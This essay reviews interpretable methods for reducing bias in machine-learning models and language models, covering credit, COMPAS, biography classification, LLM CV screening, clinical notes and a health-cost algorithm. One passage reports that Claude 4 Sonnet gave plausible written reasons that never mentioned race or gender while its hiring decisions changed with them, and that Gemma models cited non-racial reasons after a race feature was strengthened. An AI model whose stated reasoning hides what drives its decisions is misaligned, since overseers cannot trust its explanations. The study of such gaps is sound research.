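The readable version ranked defendants about as well and as fairly as the unreadable model it came from. It also shows how it changes people's attributes, which they may dislike. Cerrato and colleagues raise the objection that such changes amount to rewriting someone's personal history, which could be unlawful. They reply that all methods of this family alter people's data, and that theirs at least lets someone inspect the alteration and reject it. This is a good reason to prefer the readable version, but it doesn't answer a defendant who objects to both versions.

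In a longer study, *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) applied the design to several models and four datasets. With one exception, the readable models showed no statistically significant difference in fairness from their unreadable counterparts. A more serious problem was that the corrections often differed between models in size, and even in whether they were positive or negative. One model widened the gap in prior offences between Black and white defendants and still produced a fair result overall.

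This can happen because later layers of the network can reverse or outweigh a correction. Cerrato and colleagues found the most intuitive corrections in models with only one layer after the correction. They suggest that a practitioner could discard models whose corrections look excessive or odd. That would make the system easier to explain, but on this evidence it could also rule out a model with fair outcomes.

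### Changing as few decisions as possible

A bank may already have a model that experts have spent months checking. Replacing it would mean checking everything again, so the bank has reason to want a small repair that it can understand. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, designed a method called COMMOD for this purpose. It keeps the old model and multiplies its score:

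g(x) = σ(r(x) · f(x))

The old model's score, f(x), is in log-odds, which are positive when the probability is above 50% and negative when it is below. The multiplier r(x) depends on the person's features, and σ converts the result back into a probability. Suppose the old model gives an applicant a 62% chance of repaying and the bank approves anyone above 50%. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers the probability to 56%, and she still gets the loan. The decision flips only if the multiplier is negative; at −0.5, for example, the probability falls to 44% and the bank refuses her.

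To keep the multiplier readable, COMMOD computes it as a weighted sum of a few "concepts", each of which is a weighted sum of a few features. Training then minimises:

L = E − aS + bR + cK

E is the error in predicting the true outcome. S is the error of an adversary that predicts race from the new scores, and the minus sign favors scores that make the adversary fail. R measures how far the multipliers are from 1, and K grows when the concepts use many features or overlap. The weights a, b and c set how much fairness, stability and legibility matter relative to accuracy.

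Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on COMPAS and on a dataset of American law students, with race as the protected attribute. In an example from COMPAS, they divided the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. COMMOD changed 8% of predictions, which raised this ratio from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowered accuracy from 66% to 62%. One of the two concepts in this example responded mainly to older defendants, and the other to a particular category of crime. Across both datasets, COMMOD generally changed fewer predictions than rival methods with similar accuracy and fairness, though the advantage was slight when the fairness target was modest.

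The evidence that people can understand the changes is weaker. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict whose outcome had changed, and the trees predicted COMMOD's changes better than those of two rival methods. This suggests that the people COMMOD affects can be described briefly, but the study did not test whether loan officers or defendants could use such a description. The concepts are also unnamed, so a person has to work out what each one stands for from the weights. A negative multiplier reverses the old model's decision, so knowing that a concept makes a reversal more likely for older people does not show whether those people gain or lose.

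Making few changes can also mean refusing people who would otherwise be approved. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, up to the point of parity, a fixed number of changes raises the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one most if all of them are of one type, either more approvals for the group with the lower rate or more refusals for the other. Suppose 400 women apply and the bank approves 80, while 100 men apply and it approves 40. To equalise the rates, it could approve another 80 women or refuse another 20 men. Refusing the men takes fewer changes, but no more women are approved. COMMOD's preference for few changes favours this option, though the method won't necessarily choose it, because accuracy also counts in training.

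### Scoring words for what they reveal

Methods for text need a different design, because a biography has no column for sex that they could correct. In *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, He, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked on predicting a person's profession from a short online biography. Their method uses rationales, the words that a model selects from a text and bases its prediction on.

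They first trained one model to select the words that reveal gender. Each word gets a gender score, b, which is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that this model selects the word. They then trained a second model to select words that reveal the profession, which gives each word a task score, t, in the same way. During this training, each word i incurs a penalty:

D(i) = t(i) + b(i) − A if b(i) > A, and otherwise 0

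The threshold A sets how much a word may reveal about gender before it costs anything. The full objective is:

C = T + γΣD(i)

T combines the error in predicting professions with a term that discourages selecting too many words, and γ sets the weight of the penalties. For example, if A is 1 and the gender model selects the word "professor" with probability 0.9, b is 2.3. If the profession model selects it with probability 0.8, t is 1.6 and the penalty is 2.9. If that probability falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to 1.5. The gender scores are already fixed at this stage, so training can reduce the penalty only by making the profession model rely less on the word. In one of the paper's examples, the model relies on "NYU" and "teaches" instead of "professor".

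This method identified the right profession, out of 28, for 79.6% of biographies, compared with 81.3% for a model that used the full text without debiasing. For each profession, He and colleagues also compared the shares of men and women whom the model classified correctly. The typical gap (the root mean square across professions) fell from 0.184 to 0.054. An adversarial method reached nearly the same gap, 0.057, but its accuracy fell to 36.1%.

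InterFair, a system from the same research group, let people adjust these scores. Majumder, He and McAuley (2022), in *INTERFAIR*, froze the trained model and showed users its prediction along with the words it had selected. A user could object in ordinary English, for example by pointing out that "Angela Lindvall" is a woman's name. The language model GPT-3 translated the comment into a label for each word, with 1 for "high", 0 for "low" and no change for words that the comment did not concern. The system then blended the old gender score with the user's:

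new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × user's score

The new gender scores changed the task scores for that biography only, which could also change its prediction. Ten people with no formal training in machine learning worked on 500 test biographies. In one setting they had to leave the predicted profession alone, and in the other they could change it if it seemed wrong. The table shows the better of two ways of applying their feedback.

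| | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no debiasing | 81.1% | 0.98 |
| Debiased model before feedback | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| After feedback, prediction locked | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| After feedback, prediction open to change | 85.2% | 0.33 |

InterFair is now dated, since language models have replaced its type of classifier and GPT-3 is long out of date. Its results also call for caution. The gain in accuracy is about 25 biographies in 500, and some of it may have nothing to do with bias, because a person who reads a biography can often tell the subject's occupation.

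The bias score comes from a separate gender detector, which predicts the subject's gender from the highlighted words. A lower score means those words reveal less about gender. The score does not measure whether the model recognises female surgeons as often as male ones, and Majumder and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### A readable change and a fair outcome

The amount of gender information a model encodes and the gap in its performance between men and women may not change together. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained models on 8,000 biographies of people in five medical professions. They measured how accurately another classifier could recover gender from each model's internal representation, and how much the model's performance differed between men and women.

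| Method | Gender recovered | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 93.2% | 2.0 points |
| Replace names and gendered words with neutral ones | 65.4% | 4.2 points |
| Penalise overconfident predictions | 96.0% | 1.0 point |

The model that revealed the least about gender had the widest performance gap, and one that revealed a great deal had the narrowest. With 1,000 test biographies, differences this small may partly be noise, but they don't support the idea that hiding gender makes performance equal.

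Brandl and colleagues also tried three methods that make a model base its prediction on a selected rationale. All three lowered performance for men, the group for whom the model already did worse, and two widened the gap. This shows that highlighting a model's evidence isn't enough to make the model fairer. It isn't evidence against the design of He and colleagues, because these three methods had no penalty for gendered words.

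A newer experiment is more encouraging. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect hate speech with the objective L = T + αD. T is the ordinary error, D measures how much a post-hoc explanation attributes the prediction to words that name a race, gender or religion, and α sets the weight of D. The penalty reduced several gaps between groups, most consistently the gap in how often the models missed hateful comments, with little or no loss of accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that such penalties could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues think their results differed because they chose α by measuring fairness, whereas the earlier work chose it by accuracy alone.

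Some image classifiers first score a picture for named concepts and then classify it using only those scores. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) found that the scores carried hidden information unrelated to the concepts' meanings, so a concept's name is only a rough guide to what the model gets from it. The paper's best method filtered the concepts and added an adversary, which cut bias amplification (the extent to which a model exaggerates associations in its training data) by 28% with very little loss of accuracy. People could then inspect how the weight of each concept had shifted. Other methods adjust individual neurons instead of named features, as in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026).

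### Who decides how much to use?

Majumder et al. and He et al. argue that a model should sometimes use sensitive information "fairly" instead of losing all of it. For example, if a method hides every word that reveals gender in a biography of a congressman who is good at singing, it also hides "congressman", and the model may conclude that he is a singer. They want a model to ignore sensitive information that doesn't help with the task and use as little as possible of the information that does.

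The example is persuasive because "congressman" states the man's job and reveals his gender only incidentally. But "she" also helps predict that someone is a nurse, since most nurses in the data are women, and a model that uses it will tend to overlook male nurses. Brandl and colleagues tested an extreme case in which every nurse in the training data was a woman and every surgeon a man. Of the debiasing methods they tried on these data, only replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones gave useful results for male nurses, and the others identified none. Since stereotypes can also help a model predict, a word's usefulness for the task cannot settle whether it is fair to use.

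He and colleagues face the same difficulty in detecting toxic comments. Their method keeps the word "homosexuals" as evidence that one comment is toxic, which they consider fair because the word often appears in homophobic comments. But gay people also use such words about themselves, so a filter that treats the words as a sign of toxicity may silence the people it should protect. He and colleagues concede that the decision is delicate, and suggest alerting users when the model relies on such a word.

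In all these designs, a setting determines how much debiasing to apply. The rationale method uses a threshold, A, which He and colleagues describe as a trade-off for the end user to consider. A minimal threshold removes every word that reveals gender but makes predictions considerably less accurate. In COMMOD, the developers choose the three weights. InterFair lets users decide case by case. Its makers admit that a user could push a prediction towards more bias, and they want monitoring agencies to prevent this.

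The form of the control affects who can use it. In a pilot study for InterFair, five people without a technical background were confused about how changing a word's weight would reduce bias, and preferred to write a sentence. Five others who had taken a relevant course managed the weights without trouble. The subjects of the biographies had no say in either case. A loan applicant would likewise have no say if a bank chose the setting privately, however readable the result. The bank could at least publish its setting, along with the approval and error rates for men and women under the alternatives. Those figures would let outsiders argue about the choice, but would not show why the groups' records differ, which some researchers think a debiasing method must also disclose.

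## Can bias be found and removed inside a language model?

The methods described so far correct features or words that people can name. Employers now also screen job applications with large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. These models are harder to correct in this way because they compute thousands of unlabelled numbers for every word of a CV. But attributes such as gender tend to leave a regular pattern in these numbers, and researchers have tried to reduce bias by editing that pattern while the model runs.

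### How gender can be a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this running total, known as the residual stream, to a highway that carries information through the model.

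A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Nobody can draw the larger space, but the same geometry applies. Suppose researchers give a model hundreds of job applications in two versions, identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. They record the activations at some layer and average them for each version. Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives a direction in the space. The further an application lies along that direction, the more its activations resemble those of the applications with women's names.

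Researchers look for directions because single numbers rarely stand for single concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Under this arrangement, called superposition, changing one number would disturb many concepts at once.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used such directions to make models ignore race and gender. Let v be the activations for one token, and let u be the gender direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·u (multiply the matching entries and add the results) gives the position of v along that direction. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit should move every application to b and leave everything else about it alone, so it may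 only add some multiple of u:

v′ = v + cu

The new position is v′·u = v·u + c, because u·u = 1. This equals b when c = b − v·u, which gives the edit:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

By Pythagoras's theorem, it is also the smallest change that reaches the midpoint, since any other would add a sideways movement.

In an invented example with two numbers per token, the women's average is (8, 9) and the men's is (2, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at positions 12 and 2 along u, so the midpoint is b = 7. The example then compares one CV under two names.

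| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, v | (10, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Position along u, v·u | 10 | 5 |
| Distance from the midpoint, v·u − b | 3 | −2 |
| Edited activations, v′ | (8.2, 2.6) | (8.2, 2.6) |

After the edit the two versions are identical, so nothing the model computes from them can depend on the name. They match exactly because in this example they differed only along u. In a real model they would differ in other directions too, and later layers might recover gender from the remaining differences.

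When calculating u, Karvonen and Marks also divided each number's difference by how much that number usually varies, so that a few erratic numbers would not dominate the direction. They then applied the edit for race and gender together, at every token and every layer.

They chose the midpoint after trying the simpler option of setting the position to zero. In the example, that would move both versions to (4, −3), which is further down the gender direction than either group's average. In early tests, setting the position to zero left one family of models, Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

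### A hiring test with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs from information technology workers to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and female or male. They asked each model whether to interview the person, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings. One wording warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups.

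When the prompt contained little else, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

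Results for the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, varied unpredictably with the prompt. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, the models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but adding the demand for high selectivity brought them back. An employer who tests one prompt therefore learns little about how a model will respond to another. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the praise of diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting those passages left the gaps about the same.

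A larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found gaps in the same direction. The models tuned to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, so the models did not simply copy human discrimination. However, in the hiring task of *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), no model showed a significant difference by race or gender.

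Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the gaps. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. One CV described a long career in military and government IT. Under the name Tamika Williams, the output described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it cited a lack of experience at modern technology companies and recommended rejection. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to see the problem.

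Editing the activations worked much better than instructions. In four open models, it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from short synthetic scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It still worked when the CVs had no names but listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Deleting names, the usual way to anonymise a CV, would not have removed that clue to race.

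The edit requires access to the activations, and it also had side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the share of candidates each model recommended for interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Recommended before | Recommended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
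| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three models lost about a point or less on the exam, and the smallest lost 3.7. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the recommendation rate mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers of Black and white candidates and a 12-point gap, raising the white candidates' rate to match the Black candidates' would raise the average by only 6 points. The average rose by 13.5, so the edit also seems to have made the model more likely to recommend candidates in general. An employer would want to know that before using the edited model, even though the gap had almost closed.

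### Looking for features without naming them first

To calculate a gender direction, researchers must decide in advance to look for gender, and the direction does not show what else the model associates with it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that splits activations into many features without such guidance. It converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h:

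h ≈ Wz + k

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, W holds a direction for each feature, and k is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. If this succeeds, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. People identify the concept by reading the texts that activate the feature most. They can then change the feature's strength, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model.

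Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to two small models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. First they had to correct some of the features' labels. One feature was labeled in a public database as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to mentions of heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace then looked for the features that best predicted whether hospital notes described a Black or white patient. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that fired on terms such as "African-American". It also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. A doctor could not have guessed these associations from the model's answers.

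To test whether the feature affected those answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The comparison is slightly uneven because Ahsan and Wallace had to take the "white" feature from a later layer, as the candidates in the same layer also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

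The prompt asked the models to state the patient's race, and after the change they usually wrote that the patient was Black. Yet none of the reasons they gave for the risk mentioned race. In one case the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

### Removing the feature

If strengthening a feature causes bias, removing it might reduce bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on an artificial task, in which the models invented short descriptions of patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

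| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature reduced the share more than an instruction did. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, which is reasonable when it starts at 99%. But two of these conditions are more common among Black patients, and they set no target share.

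The next tasks were closer to clinical work. The models read versions of real patient notes that described the same patient as African-American or white, and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also read pain cases in which the right answer was always to offer medication. In all five combinations of task and model, changing the race significantly shifted the log-odds of "yes". The largest shift, for fibroids, was 0.51, enough to turn a 50% probability into 62%. The smaller model was more willing to give pain medication to Black patients, so the bias did not always run against them.

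Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature they could identify as related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial difference shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and stayed the same in the other three tests. Removing race features in five layers at once did not help either. A sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse it reversed the difference, making the model suspect white patients more.

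### Why one edit worked and the other didn't

Editing worked in hiring, where instructions failed, but instructions did better in the clinical tasks. The two studies used different methods, tasks and models, and neither tested the other's method on its own task, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

The method probably matters. Karvonen and Marks calculated their direction from the full difference between the groups' average activations and edited every layer. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features with recognisable labels, in one layer or five, which would have left any information about race in other features intact.

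Other studies suggest that this can easily happen. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a preliminary draft on mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann found clear differences between a model's activations for Black and white applicants, but could not trace them to particular features of a sparse autoencoder. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared three sets of sparse autoencoders. Removing features related to stereotypes reduced bias strongly with one set but hardly at all with the other two, so when an edit fails, the choice of autoencoder may be as much the reason as the model itself.

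Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the task matters, because a model asked to invent a patient may represent race in one place, while in a long clinical note race is spread out and mixed with medical concepts. Removing all of it could then also remove knowledge that a doctor needs. They add that having to work out whether each medical feature actually stood for race would defeat the purpose of an interpretable method. CV screening has less of this problem, because race has no legitimate bearing on whether someone can run a computer network.

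Model size may play a part too, since Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion weights. Their instructions also worked at first, but stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail to the prompt. Ahsan and Wallace did not vary the prompt in this way, so their instruction might likewise fail in a hospital's own software.

### Does an edit work elsewhere, and what does it damage?

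An edit would be much more useful if it worked on tasks it wasn't designed for. Karvonen and Marks had some reason to doubt that it would, because Nguyen and Tan had found that edits to race directions generalised poorly from one prompt template to another. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested transfer directly in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. Their model was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but it worked on tables instead of text. It predicted urinary tract infections in young children and reoffending among the defendants in the COMPAS data.

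Anderson and colleagues calculated four race directions, two from each dataset, and tested each on both datasets. They measured how much the predicted probability changed, on average, when they changed a person's race. The edit reduced this effect in seven of the eight tests, including all four that used a direction from the other dataset. In the eighth, the edit used a direction from the COMPAS data and increased the effect on that same dataset.

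Accuracy fell by as much as 5.5 percentage points. When Anderson and colleagues had a language model adjust each person's other features to fit the changed race, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, but the resulting directions also removed less of race's effect. The results are encouraging evidence of transfer, but they come from one model and two tables with few columns.

Evidence about damage to other abilities is mixed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of steering two Gemma-2 models towards a chosen concept and measured the side effects on knowledge, mathematics, fluency, safety and social bias. Whenever a method that edited activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt, it also did more damage overall. Stronger edits generally did more damage.

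Their study covered hundreds of general concepts, not fairness in particular. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reported a more favourable result on a fairness problem. Six open models tended to continue text in African American English with standard English. Adding a dialect direction to the models' activations raised the share of continuations that matched the writer's dialect from 30–44% to 50–66%. This worked better than prompting or further training, and changed scores on MMLU and a test of school mathematics by no more than 2.5 points. The models still often used standard English, so the edit reduced the bias but did not remove it. Fairness here required the models to respond more to a trait linked to race, the opposite of what it required in hiring.

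An edit can also improve a bias score without changing the bias. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes. Some of its questions ask which of two people did something when the text does not reveal the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is:

score = a × (2p − 1)

Here a is the share of questions for which the model names a person, and p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model names someone 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers. Its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If an edit makes it name someone only 45% of the time, the score falls to 0.18, even though 70% of the answers that name someone still follow the stereotype.

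Li and colleagues tested for this with 1,500 questions for which the text did give the answer. After the edit, the model wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8% of them. The problem depends on the model. After they edited one of the Llama models, it followed stereotypes less often but answered about as often as before. They recommend reporting the answer rate next to the bias score. The equivalent for hiring would be to report the interview rate next to the gap.

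### Finding an association without finding its origin

Changing a model's activations can support a claim about what causes its decisions, but it may show only what the model could do rather than what it normally does. Tripathy and Buckmann gave a Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical within each pair except that one name suggested a Black applicant and the other a white applicant. The model's approval rates did not differ by race, but its activations for the two groups grew further apart through most of the layers. Adding the average difference to the model's activations for an application could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds.

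They conclude that checking a model's outputs is not enough. However, the weakest intervention they tried was five times the average difference between the groups, so it pushed the model well beyond what a change of name does. In ordinary use, the model's activations reflected the applicants' race, but it treated them alike. This is more a risk than a bias, but the hiring study gives a reason to take it seriously, since models that looked fair in a simple test became biased when the prompt changed.

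A layer where people can correct a bias does not necessarily produce most of that bias. Anderson and colleagues chose the layer where race seemed to matter most. Disabling it removed only 1.6% of race's effect on the predictions, yet steering at that layer still worked.

An edit also doesn't show how the association got into the model. The direction that Karvonen and Marks removed would look the same whether the preference for Black and female candidates came from internet text or from the developer's later attempts to prevent discrimination. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers train a model to follow instructions and social norms. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. Part of this increase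 is less worrying than it sounds, because post-training also made the models respond three to five times as strongly to qualifications, which they had largely ignored before.

Wang and colleagues then examined the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. Among its safety examples, material in favour of equal treatment was 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. They think this imbalance helps explain why disabled candidates fared worse, which is plausible, but they did not check by retraining a model on balanced examples. They could investigate the cause only because they had earlier versions of the models and, for Olmo-3, the training data, and no one can reconstruct either from a finished model's activations.

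## Must a debiasing method also explain why the bias exists?

An engineer can reduce a bias without knowing how it got into a model. There is an argument that this isn't enough:

1. The right remedy for a bias depends on its source, meaning the process that produced it.
2. A readable debiasing method shows what it changed, but not where the bias came from.
3. Regulators and the people affected therefore cannot judge the remedy unless someone also discloses the source.

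Smart and Kasirzadeh come close to this position. They say that ensuring accountability in high-stakes decisions could require analyzing the society around a model as well as the model itself.

The second step is hard to dispute, because a corrected credit history or an edit to a language model's activations looks the same whatever caused the bias. The other two steps need more support.

### A readable model with the wrong target

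Suppose a hospital has 400 places in a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex illnesses. It ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care next year, assuming that sicker patients need more expensive care. Groups A and B each have 500 patients and are equally ill. In each group, 100 have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to five. But at every level of illness, patients in group B receive care that costs only 70% as much as group A's.

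| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

In this invented example, each patient's costs stay the same from year to year, so the hospital can use a one-line model that predicts next year's cost will equal this year's. Anyone can read this model, and its predictions are always right. Ranking patients by predicted cost gives 300 places to group A and 100 to group B. Patients in A with three conditions get places because they cost $6,000, while patients in B with four conditions are left out because they cost $5,600. If the hospital ranked patients by their number of conditions, each group would get 200 places.

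Deleting the group label changes nothing, because the model never used it. Adding more records from group B would only show the same lower cost of care. As in Smart and Kasirzadeh's hospital example, a feature attribution would correctly identify cost but would not reveal the unequal care behind it.

Reserving 200 places for each group would solve the problem here only because the groups are equally ill. In the real case behind this example, the groups differed in how ill they were.

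### The health-care algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health. This let them study both how large the bias was and how it arose.

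The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

A given score predicted similar costs for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure. Patients with similar predicted costs differed in health because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

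Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many people this affected by simulating a swap. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a share that no actual model achieved. The difference measures how far the algorithm was from treating equally ill patients equally.

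They then trained three new models that differed only in their target, again without using race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

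Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. The new model captured less of the future spending but more of the illness, so whether it was less accurate depends on what the programme is for.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

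The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected, so they were already flagged at a higher rate than white patients. Equalising the flag rates, a common fairness correction, would have taken places away from Black patients, who were already getting too few for how ill they were. This strongly supports the first step of the argument.

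The case also shows that a source of bias can have causes of its own. To repair the algorithm, people had to know that cost understated the needs of Black patients, but not why. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, such as trouble getting transport or time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. But they did not work out how much each reason contributed, which would matter more for repairing the health system than for repairing the algorithm.

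### Explaining a model by its surroundings

Smart and Kasirzadeh want explanations to reach this further layer. A socio-structural explanation traces a model's output to the institutions and inequalities that shaped its data and use. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote an original and thoughtful exam" is true but doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students might have done so and only one could get the A. A better explanation is that the teacher would give only one A and Mary's exam was the best.

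They then imagine a model that recommends men over women for executive jobs. A SHAP analysis shows that ten years of leadership experience adds 0.4 to one man's score, while seven years adds only 0.2 to a woman's. Auditors find that 85% of the executives in the company's hiring records were men. The model also deducts points for career gaps, which 40% of the female candidates and 10% of the men had, often because of childcare. The company could respond by limiting how much continuous experience counts, adding records of successful executives who had career gaps, or having a person review candidates who ranked low mainly because of a gap.

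Looking outside a model, as in this example, can suggest remedies that an attribution would not. However, such explanations can be hard to prove. The 85% figure might reflect biased hiring, a shortage of female applicants, or both. And if career gaps didn't predict how well executives performed, the company could drop the penalty without knowing what caused the gaps. The structural explanation matters more if gaps do predict something relevant, because the company must then decide whether women's careers should suffer because they raise children.

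Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that these explanations require sociological knowledge that many developers lack, and that they are not useful in every case.

### Matching the remedy to the source

A bad target is only one possible source of bias. The table compares it with two others.

| Source | Example | A remedy that fits | A remedy that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad target | Cost stands in for medical need | Predict need | Collect more cost records |
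| Thin data | A scanner's training data contains few young patients | Collect more scans of young patients | Change a target that is already sound |
| Real difference caused by past injustice | Low pay leads to more missed repayments | Change lending policy, or address the low pay | Relabel real defaults as mistakes |

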